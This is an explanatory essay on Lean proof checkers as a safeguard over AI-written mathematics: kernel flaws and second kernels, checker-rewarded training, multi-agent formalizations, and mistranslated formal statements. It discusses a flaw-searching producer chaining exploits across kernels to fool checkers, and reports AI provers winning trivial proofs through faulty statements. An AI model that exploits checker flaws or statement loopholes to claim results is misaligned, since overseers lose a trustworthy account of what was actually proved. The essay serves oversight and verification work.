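The usual safeguard against a flawed kernel is to check the proof with a second one. The main alternative to Lean's official C++ kernel is Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, as noted in Lean's slides from June 2026. But the kernels usually agree, and an overseer then wants to know how strongly their agreement supports the proof.

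How much protection a second kernel adds depends on whether the two kernels tend to have the same flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that each kernel has a 10% chance of containing an undiscovered flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both kernels are flawed is 1%. If half of each kernel's flaws are shared, that chance rises to about 5%, and when both are flawed, a single trick is usually enough to fool them both.

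Lean's release notes and de Moura's postmortem report how the alternatives fared against four of the flaws found in the summer of 2026:

| Flaw in official Lean | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters in nested types | Not affected | Affected |
| Comparisons that depended on earlier ones | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
| Data extracted from a proof | Affected | Believed unaffected |
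| Overflowing memory counter | Not affected | Not reported |

So each alternative shared one of the four flaws with the official kernel. Independent mistakes would overlap far less often. Lean4Lean's shared flaw is easy to explain, because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel. But for each flaw, at least one of the two alternatives was apparently unaffected, so an overseer who ran both would have had a good chance of catching any exploit that used only one flaw.

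The Collatz disproof used two flaws, one in the official kernel and one in nanoda. Nanoda checked the parameters that the official kernel missed, but when a proof extracted a component from a structure, it didn't verify the name of the structure's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this flaw, and Bailey's project had fixed it, a week before the official kernel's flaw became public. Kumar's proof passed both checkers because it put an expression that the older version of nanoda would wrongly accept in the place that the official kernel didn't check. Lean4Lean shared the official kernel's flaw, so it might have accepted the proof as well.

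It is unclear why the two flaws surfaced within days of each other. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such flaws. Either way, multiplying probabilities is of little use against a producer that searches for flaws, because the producer can look for one in each kernel and combine them. A second kernel still makes the search harder, as long as the overseer keeps both up to date.

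The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers, listed 36 of them in November 2026. It ran each on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, and 27 accepted none of the invalid proofs. On the arena's standard measure of computing time, nanoda checks all of Mathlib in 16 minutes, about half the official kernel's time, and the fastest checker takes just over one minute, so computing time is a poor reason to rely on a single kernel.

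Many of the 36 checkers are not independent. Some are versions of the same program for different machines, and an earlier entrant, sonanoda, was a modified copy of nanoda, according to Lean Kernel Arena. Checkers from four apparently separate projects also wrongly accepted the same invalid proof about nested types. One of them, vow-lean-kernel, was written entirely by the AI agent Claude Code. It is described on Lean Kernel Arena as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two of the 97 invalid proofs. If many authors use the same few models to write their kernels, the results may share errors even when nobody has copied any code.

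A good score is also better evidence that a checker is free of old flaws than of new ones, because developers can download the tests and repair their checkers until they pass. The official kernel now rejects every invalid proof in the suite, but it would also have scored well in June 2026, before any of the summer's flaws were known.

A checker can decline a proof that it isn't equipped to judge. Con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust, each accepted none of the invalid proofs but declined three of them, along with six valid ones. Lean4Lean rejected all the invalid proofs but also seven valid ones. These errors take up some of an overseer's time, but they are better than wrongly accepting a proof, which could lead her to act on a false result.

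### How much belongs in the kernel

In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode. He acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, but he objected to the amount of machinery that systems such as Lean put in the kernel. HOL Light's kernel is only about 500 lines long and has no built-in support for nested types. When a user defines one, code outside the kernel constructs it from simpler notions and proves that it has the right properties, so a mistake in that code can't produce a false theorem.

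Lean's history supports him. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections, which extract a component from a structure, to the kernel. These additions introduced some soundness bugs. In 2026, Hanson's malformed number exploited the fast arithmetic, the Collatz disproof exploited nested types, and both nanoda's own flaw and the one it shared with the official kernel involved projections. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because nobody had today's AI models to search Lean 3 for flaws.

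The extra machinery also allows shorter proofs. Lean's kernel can compute with recursive functions, so the one-word proof `rfl` can settle a long calculation, whereas HOL Light has to derive each step from its basic rules. In the postmortem, de Moura defends Lean's approach by attributing the July flaw to the implementation rather than Lean's underlying theory. He also argues that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. Lean's developers have promised to invest in more kernels, testing and defensive checks.

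Paulson's approach, a small kernel, reduces the number of flaws, while de Moura's, checking with more than one kernel, reduces the chance that any single flaw lets a false proof pass. De Moura's argument depends more heavily on the kernels being independent, and the table above gives some reason to doubt that they are. A person can also read all of a small kernel. But adopting one would mean redesigning Lean, while an overseer can run a second kernel today.

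### Proving that a checker is sound

A more ambitious safeguard is to prove that a checker never accepts a false proof. Carneiro began this work with Lean4Lean, proving parts of the kernel correct and finding a soundness bug in the process. The work was incomplete and did not reveal the July flaw. Finishing it would have required proving that the kernel handles the parameters of nested types correctly, and that proof would have failed.

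A full proof that the checker is sound has two parts. The first shows that the checker follows the rules, so whatever it accepts has a derivation in Lean's type theory as written on paper. The second shows that the rules are consistent, so nobody can derive False from them. The first part is more useful in practice, because the kernel flaws of 2026 were failures to follow the rules.

For the second part, Carneiro had already shown that Lean is consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, stays consistent when any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is assumed to exist. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by the usual ways of building bigger sets. Lean needs them because it arranges its types in levels, with each level containing the one below as a single object, and a set that can model a whole level has to be enormous. If ZFC is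 consistent, it can't prove that such sizes exist. Each Lean proof uses only finitely many levels, so some finite number of these cardinals is always enough.

Doing the whole proof inside Lean would not remove the assumption about large cardinals. If Lean could prove, without further axioms, that a complete checker for its own rules never accepts a proof of False, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out unless Lean is inconsistent. A soundness proof must therefore either assume something that Lean can't prove or show only that the program follows the rules. The assumption need not worry an overseer much, since set theorists have studied such cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction.

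The gap between a proved program and a running one matters more in practice. A soundness proof normally covers a checker's source code, so the overseer must still trust the compiler, the memory management and the hardware. Lean4Lean is written in Lean, so it runs on Lean's runtime, where Selsam's models found the overflowing counter. The soundness proof itself also has to be checked. If Lean's official kernel checks it, a flaw in that kernel could in principle let a false soundness proof through, so it makes sense to use a kernel that doesn't depend on Lean's runtime, such as nanoda.

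## How AI systems find proofs that a checker will accept

Developers also use proof checkers to train models that write proofs. A model tries to prove a theorem, the checker accepts or rejects the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. People don't have to grade the attempts, so a model can train on millions of theorems.

### What the checker's response teaches

Some systems write a proof one tactic at a time. Suppose a model has to prove the earlier theorem that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. The model sees this goal and proposes a tactic, and Lean returns either an error or the goals that remain. Here are four possible first moves:

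| Tactic | What it does | Lean's response |
|---|---|---|
| `rfl` | Tries to prove the goal by computation | Error |
| `symm` | Swaps the two sides | New goal: n = 0 + n |
| `exfalso` | Replaces the goal with False | New goal: False |
| `induction n` | Separates zero from the successors | Two new goals, one for each case |

Lean allows every move except `rfl`. But `symm` makes no progress, and a model could keep swapping the sides forever. The tactic `exfalso` is worse because it leaves the proof stuck. It is valid, since anything follows from False, but this theorem has no contradictory assumptions from which to prove False.

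Other systems write a whole proof at once. Lean then returns a list of errors, which the model can use in its next attempt. Either way, the basic reward is the same:

```
R = 1  if the checker accepts a complete proof of the theorem
R = 0  otherwise
```

The checker reports immediately whether each step is valid, but only a finished proof shows that the steps were useful. Every step must be valid to earn R = 1, the reward for a finished proof, but validity isn't enough, since a hundred uses of `symm` are all valid and earn no reward. A model rewarded only for valid steps could learn to write valid but useless ones indefinitely, so training depends mainly on R.

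In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same theorem, and training adjusts the probability of each attempt in proportion to its reward minus the group's average reward. If all the attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. If it makes eight attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.8%. If each attempt has a 1 in 2 chance, the group contains both successes and failures 99.2% of the time. Training therefore requires many theorems that the model can prove sometimes but not always.

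This changes the contrast between process and outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues' model could earn its reward for the right number of face masks with false steps. In Lean the outcome is the proof itself, and a sound checker won't accept one with an invalid step, so rewarding the outcome also enforces the validity of the process. (The check has to be strict, or training will also reward files that compile by a shortcut.)

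Checking a proof doesn't show which of its steps were useful. If an accepted proof has 50 steps and ten are pointless, training makes all 50 more likely. If a model finds 49 good steps and misses the last, it gets no credit for any of them. Many systems therefore train a second network to estimate how promising an unfinished proof is. This network resembles the reward models that score solutions written in prose, but its mistakes matter less because a bad estimate wastes time on the wrong branch, and the kernel still checks whether the final proof is valid.

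### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which made this approach famous, in July 2024 and published the details in *Nature* in 2025. Too few formal theorems existed to train it, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. Some translations changed a problem's meaning, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still practise on the result. It tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it could learn even from false ones.

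AlphaProof searched for proofs in much the same way as AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess and Go, searched for moves. The positions were Lean's goals and the moves were tactics. A neural network suggested tactics and estimated how many more the proof would need, and the search mostly explored the promising branches. Each tactic subtracted one point, so a proof that needed ten more tactics had a value of −10 and shorter proofs scored higher.

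A tactic like `induction` produces several goals that all need proofs, which has no equivalent in chess. AlphaProof gave such a position the value of its hardest goal. If one goal needed three more tactics and the other needed ten, the value was −10, which directed the search to the goal most likely to make the proof fail. The search found proofs that the network would have missed by itself. The network then trained on those proofs and made better suggestions in the next search.

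For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also kept learning during the test. It generated many variants of each problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and trained on them while it continued to work on the original. Some variants were easy enough to prove, so the network received rewards from them before it could prove the original.

DeepMind tried the system on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. The first problem asked for all real numbers with a certain property, but a theorem has to include the answer before anyone can prove it. A language model therefore proposed answers, and AlphaProof eliminated wrong ones by disproving them.

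AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants fully solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. The result showed that a model could learn from a checker to find difficult proofs, though people wrote the formal statements of the problems for it.

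### Dividing a theorem into subgoals

A long proof is hard to find in one attempt, but Lean can check a plan for it before any of the parts are proved. Here is a plan for showing that the product of two consecutive numbers is even:

```
theorem consecutive (n : Nat) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  have h1 : 2 ∣ n ∨ 2 ∣ n + 1 := by sorry
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h3 : 2 ∣ n + 1 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
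  exact h1.elim h2 h3
```

The symbol ∣ means "divides" and ∨ means "or". The plan claims that one of the two numbers is even (h1) and that the product is even in either case (h2 and h3). Lean accepts the file with a warning about `sorry`, which confirms that the three claims would be enough to prove the theorem, but not that they are true.

Dividing a proof into separate claims can save a lot of work. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance of proving each of three claims on any attempt, independently of the others. It needs 1,000 attempts on average if it has to prove all three in the same attempt, but only about 30 if it can work on them separately and keep each success.

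To make training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek split proofs into smaller steps. A large general model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote a plan in prose and a Lean skeleton with `sorry` in place of each missing proof. A much smaller model tried to replace each `sorry` with a proof. When it had filled every gap, the researchers combined the pieces into a complete proof and paired it with the prose plan. The final model learned from these pairs and then from whether Lean accepted the proofs it wrote itself.

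The model's proofs tended to depart from its plans, so early in this second stage the researchers also rewarded it for keeping the planned claims in the finished proof. Lean can't provide this kind of process supervision, because it accepts a valid proof whether or not the proof follows the plan. The largest version of the model proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, which are at the level of school contests, but only 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a much harder contest for undergraduates.

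### Many agents working on one proof

The formal version of a research paper may need hundreds of lemmas, and a mistake in one can waste the work on many others. An agent may change a definition that a distant proof relies on, or it may repair a failing lemma by changing what it says. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, describe a system of AI agents built to contain such mistakes. The agents share a single Lean file, the blueprint, which holds every statement in both Lean and ordinary mathematical prose. They have four roles:

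- The Blueprinter reads the paper and writes the skeleton, with `sorry` in place of every proof.
- The Target-Reviewer compares the main theorems with those people asked for. It can report a mismatch but can't edit the file.
- Each Worker proves one lemma, once the lemmas it depends on have proofs, or reports that the statement looks wrong.
- The Refiner repairs the reported problems.

No agent in the system approves its own work. An ordinary program checks every proposed change, and it also rejects a change if the prose proof cites different lemmas from the Lean proof. In three runs, the system formalized all seven target theorems from two papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, proving 258 lemmas and theorems along the way. A commercial system with a single agent failed on both papers after tens of hours. Two papers are a small test. Lean checks the proofs, but a language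 model judges whether the main theorems match the paper, so the overseer knows to check that judgement.

Agents can also supply the missing signal about usefulness. Zhang and colleagues describe AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 successor to AlphaProof in which some agents edit partial proofs and call AlphaProof on the subgoals, while others rate the partial proofs to decide which to develop further. The system resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. These success rates are low, but Lean rejects wrong proofs, so a wrong attempt wastes only computing time.

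### Fermat's Last Theorem and other large projects

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected a formal version to take years. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude finished one in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib, and used about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time.

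The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). Prove2Me arranges a project as a network of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could see which statements were ready to prove, search existing statements by their English descriptions, and work without loading everyone else's proofs.

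According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line goal. The AI agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early. They also corrected each other's reasoning. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's planned proof relied on a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions, and the second agent dropped the plan. Progress was hard to predict. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished that evening.

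The agents were formalizing a known argument, and they adapted 106 files from earlier projects by people. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, concludes in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that the result reveals nothing about mathematics. But it shows a lot about what AI systems can formalize. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, has passed both Comparator and nanoda, and has the same final statement as Mathlib's version of the theorem. An overseer who only wants to know whether Fermat was right can ignore the names and meanings of the other 29,510 theorems. Even if the agents had misstated Mazur's theorem, Fermat's theorem would still follow as long as they had proved everything they needed.

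This doesn't hold for a library, where people will use every theorem separately. AxiomMath, an American start-up, has announced a formal version of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry and related subjects. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, which relies on a report by TechCrunch, gives its size as about 16 million lines of Lean for 7,654 pages, or roughly 2,000 lines per page. The Fermat proof has about 100,000 lines per page of Wiles's paper, partly because Wiles could cite earlier results that the agents had to prove. But people need to check many more statements in the Stacks formalization against the original, and a single wrong definition could mislead everyone who builds on it.

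OpenAI has used its models mainly to look for new results. In October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but those without could contain errors. With this many papers, formal proofs save reviewers a lot of work, because they can run the checker and concentrate on the statements. For the other manuscripts, they must also follow the argument line by line.

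### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The alternative is blowup, in which the speed of the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. For a fluid of constant density that can't be compressed, the main equation is:

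```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f
```

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity, and f an outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that the velocity of a fluid starting at rest can blow up under a smooth force. One can easily choose a velocity that blows up and then solve the equation for f, but f normally blows up too. In OpenAI's construction, the other terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. The official problem has four versions, and this result answers the two that allow such a force.

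OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems at once, along with some easier problems. About 100 agents solved one of the easier problems by proving that solutions of the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can blow up without a force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and later shared the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, using about 130 billion tokens. Another model then spent 17 hours formalizing the written proof and checking it in Lean, so the formal and written versions may not contain the same argument.

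Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's written proof and its Lean version don't match. If he is right, the Lean proof gives no assurance about the written argument, but it would still establish the theorem if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. Hansen also proves that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result is about all possible texts and can't show that a particular translation is wrong, so his case against OpenAI's proof depends on comparing the two versions.

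Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that independent review of the 166-page paper was still incomplete later that month. The first two papers to study the construction assumed it was correct.

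On 20 November, the day he released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They claim that blowup can occur with no outside force. Whether it can is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. Tao (2026) explains their strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They use a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao considers the strategy broadly clear but says the paper still needs to be written up properly. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu also have a proof of blowup for the Euler equations without a force. Tao describes this proof as human-readable, and it has its own Lean formalization.

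Researchers now publish Lean proofs before they have a readable explanation. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) compares this use of Lean to a time-stamp for claiming a theorem early. Such a claim is harder to assess when part of the evidence is missing. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the November Navier–Stokes proof depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not yet released, and nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement expresses the real problem. Official recognition of either Navier–Stokes proof will likely take longer, because the Clay Institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

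## Whether the theorem says what was meant

A proof assistant certifies a formal statement, which consists of a theorem written in the assistant's language and every definition the theorem uses. A specification gap is any difference between the formal statement and what the person asking meant. Such gaps also arise when a program's specification is incomplete or a legal term is vague, but they are easiest to see in mathematics, where people usually agree on what a question means. As in the misread shingling problem, the proof is valid, so better kernels and stricter checks don't help.

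### True theorems that miss their target

A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so the authors of Lean and Mathlib had to choose values for expressions that mathematicians normally leave undefined. Their choices make all of these lines true:

```
example : 3 / 2 = 1 := rfl
example : 2 - 3 = 0 := rfl
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

Lean treats a bare numeral as a natural number. Division of natural numbers discards the remainder, and subtraction stops at zero. For real numbers, division by zero returns 0, which is why the third line can use 0 as a number whose reciprocal is 0. These conventions don't lead to contradictions, because the usual laws come with conditions. For example, the theorem that x / x = 1 requires x not to be 0. But the conventions can change what a statement means. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) points out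 that an AI system trying to state that 3/2 = 1.5 may leave out the type of number and prove that 3/2 = 1 instead.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from FormalMATH, a large collection of Lean problems. The problem compares the set M of numbers of the form a² + 1 with the set N of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so N contains M. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0, so b² − 4b becomes 0 whenever b is less than 4. N is then {5, 10, 17, …}, and M contains N instead.

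Another FormalMATH problem has contradictory hypotheses. It concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ, and it asks for a proof that n divides a_n. The Lean version leaves out the word "positive". With a shorter name and a proof added, it reads:

```
theorem divisor_sum (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n :=
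  absurd (ha 0) (by simp)
```

Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 to be empty, so when n is 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1. No sequence can satisfy this, so the theorem is vacuously true. The same proof would also show that n never divides a_n.

Omitting the same word can also let in a worthless example:

```
theorem fermat_is_false :
    ∃ a b c n : ℕ, n > 2 ∧ a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, 3, by norm_num⟩
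```

A proof that x³ + y³ = z³ has a solution appears to refute Fermat's Last Theorem, but Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, and the proof uses 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A dropped condition does less harm when it limited the cases a theorem had to cover, because dropping it makes the theorem harder to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a contest problem about 997 points whose Lean version did not require the points to be different. That version is false, since all the points could be in the same place, so an overseer will never receive a valid proof of it.

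A statement can also ask for too little. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks contestants to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and to determine when the two sides of the inequality are equal. In one widely used Lean version, the theorem is:

```
theorem imo_1983_p6 (a b c : ℝ)
    (h₀ : 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c)
    (h₁ : c < a + b) (h₂ : b < a + c) (h₃ : a < b + c) :
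    0 ≤ a^2*b*(a-b) + b^2*c*(b-c) + c^2*a*(c-a)
```

Everything here is correct, but the second half of the question is missing. A later version adds that equality holds exactly when a = b and b = c.

Faulty definitions are harder to notice because they are often far from the theorem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a repository, led by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 formal statements, including 1,642 open research conjectures. One of its definitions concerned groups, which are collections of elements with an operation like addition. Someone picks a finite set of generators and counts the elements reachable within n steps. (In the integers, steps of 1 up or down reach 2n + 1 numbers.) The group has polynomial growth if the count is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The repository's definition originally ended with this line:

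```
∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
```

Zero steps reach one element, the starting point, so when n is 0 the definition requires 1 ≤ C·0ᵈ. If d is 1 or more, the right side is 0 and the requirement fails. If d is 0, the right side is C for every n, so the group can have at most C elements. Only finite groups could therefore meet the definition. A difficult theorem by Mikhail Gromov describes the structure of every group with polynomial growth, but its conclusion is obvious for finite groups, so a prover could have proved the theorem, as stated with this faulty definition, in a few lines. The corrected definition requires the inequality only for n > 0.

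### How often formal statements are wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to compare provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. Some of the collections have several corrected or converted versions, so the audit covered 13 versions, with about 10,000 problems in total.

Most of the work fell to static checkers, programs that look for risky patterns in a statement. When such a checker sees a division, for example, it tries to prove that the denominator can't be zero, and reports the statement only if it fails. Other checkers search for values that make the theorem false or for hypotheses that contradict each other. Together they produced 4,833 findings, of which these were the main types:

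| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Division by something that might be 0 | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers that might stop at 0 | 796 |
| A function such as the square root used outside its normal domain | 540 |
| Whole-number division that might discard a remainder | 538 |
| An axiom among the problems | 199 |
| A counterexample to the theorem | 79 |

Most findings are only warnings. A denominator may be safe for a reason the checker couldn't detect, and a fault that appears in several copies of a collection is counted several times. For 398 findings, the fault is certain because the checker produced machine-checkable evidence of it. Half of these were problems in ProverBench stated as axioms, which a prover could "solve" by citing them.

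Static checkers examine only the formal statement, so they can't detect that it omits half of the original question. In ProofNet, a collection of exercises from undergraduate textbooks, the static checkers raised 82 warnings about the original version and proved five faults. *Ground False*, however, reports an audit that compared 367 of ProofNet's formal statements with their sources and found problems in 204 of them (56%). Of these, 104 were false, and the other 100 were not false but failed to match the exercise. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) likewise found discrepancies in more than half of the problems in miniF2F.

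Deciding whether a discrepancy matters takes mathematical judgement, and experts can get it wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss an exercise about linear maps whose Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. They call the condition essential, but the result holds in any dimension because every subspace of a vector space has a complement. (In infinite dimensions this depends on the axiom of choice, which Lean includes.) The Lean theorem is more general than the exercise, so a proof of it also proves the exercise.

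Language models can read the question, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tested them as auditors, on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but about three-quarters of the faults it reported were false alarms. It was much better at detecting a missing condition or a wrong definition than a subtle change of meaning in translation. A model like this can direct a human reader to suspicious statements, but the reader still needs to check them.

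Faulty statements distort provers' scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults, on which two provers had scored zero, and one prover then solved three and the other two. But when they replaced ProofNet's weakened statements with corrected ones, the provers' success rates fell, because the weakened statements had been easier.

### Proofs that succeed on a technicality

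First Proof is a set of ten research problems for AI systems. Shortly before its organizers released their solutions, Tao warned about the proofs people might claim. He thinks a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence when people use Lean correctly, but that the certificate may be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if an AI system wrote the proof without supervision from a Lean expert. He lists additional axioms and malicious metaprogramming, which an overseer can guard against with Comparator. He also lists subtle errors in the statement that make it provable on a technicality, and considers these a particular risk when AI wrote the statement too.

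This happened with problem 480 on a website that collects the questions of Paul Erdős. The problem concerns an infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, and asks whether infinitely many pairs m and n satisfy

```
|x(m+n) − x(m)| ≤ 1 / (√5 · n)
```

Here n can't be 0, because the right side would be undefined. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the Lean version mistakenly excluded m = 0 instead of n = 0. When n is 0, the left side is a number minus itself, which is 0. Lean also evaluates the right side as 0, so the inequality holds for every m. The mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, used this error to give a trivial proof.

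Problem 124 is less clear-cut. In November 2025 Aristotle produced a proof of it that attracted a lot of attention. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, explained in Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion on Lean's forum, that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version appeared in the original paper, and Bloom speculated that Erdős may have miswritten the question when he repeated it later. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count this case as an error in the formal statement. *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges that the statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but says that Aristotle's proof didn't use it. On that account, the proof answers a question that Erdős published, though perhaps not the one he had in mind. A perfect translation into Lean would not have resolved this, because the ambiguity was in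 the English.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, give some idea of how often a successful proof is of a statement that doesn't say what was meant. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra work on 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, 92 of which were open when it forecast its chances. It answered 11 of the 92, but in two of those answers it took advantage of the researchers having left conditions out of the questions. One of these questions allowed a constant to be 0, in which case an equation that should have been restrictive imposed no real condition.

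Two out of 11 is a high rate, possibly because provers succeed most easily where the statement is too weak. In a later audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, 14 did not match their source. Seven of these were still at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Even a few weak statements can make up a large share of the successes. Suppose a prover attempts a similar set of 100 statements and solves all three weak ones and 5% of the other 97. About eight proofs will succeed, and three of those successes will be spurious. An overseer who sees only the successes should therefore expect a higher error rate than in the whole collection, especially when the problems are hard.

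### Reading only what can change the meaning

The most direct defence is to read the statement and its definitions. In a large project, someone first has to work out which definitions matter. Yanahama and Sannai's tool, Lean Atlas, does this by distinguishing two places where one declaration can refer to another. A theorem's type is its statement and its value is its proof. If a definition appears only in the proof, an error in it can't change what the theorem says. The tool therefore does the following:

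1. It starts from the theorem that the overseer cares about.
2. It follows every reference in the theorem's statement, but ignores references that occur only in its proof.
3. When it reaches a definition, it follows all the references in that definition, because its content can affect the meaning of everything that uses it.
4. It repeats this until it finds nothing new, and adds any axioms in the project.

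In the previous section, an overseer could ignore 29,510 theorems in the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean Atlas automatically finds what an overseer can ignore when checking what a theorem means. One version of the prime number theorem has a network of 309 declarations in its project, but only one of them, the theorem itself, can affect its meaning. For the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement, only 14 of 227 declarations can.

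A reader who goes through the remaining declarations could catch a dropped condition, a weak conclusion or a bad definition. She is less likely to catch faults that come from Lean's conventions, because the tool treats Mathlib as trusted and leaves it out, and an expression such as b² − 4b looks the same whether or not subtraction stops at zero. Static checkers look for these faults, so it makes sense to use them with the tool. Yanahama and Sannai measured how many declarations remain, but not how long people take to read them or how many faults they find.

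### Testing a statement before trusting it

A sanity theorem is an easy result that should follow if the definitions in a formal statement are right. Proving one is like testing a function on inputs with known answers. In *Formal Conjectures*, 2,144 statements are such tests, and another 608 establish the basic properties of new definitions. Together they make up 36% of the repository, and nearly all have proofs.

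Different sanity theorems catch different faults. To catch contradictory hypotheses, an author can exhibit one object that satisfies all of them. For the theorem about sums over divisors, a suitable sequence would begin 2, 2, 6, 12, and an attempt to prove that it meets the hypothesis would have failed at n = 0. To catch a definition that only trivial objects satisfy, an author can prove that it holds for a standard nontrivial example. The integers have polynomial growth, but nobody could have proved this under the repository's first definition. A definition that includes everything would also pass this test, so the author should also prove that the definition fails for an object it should exclude.

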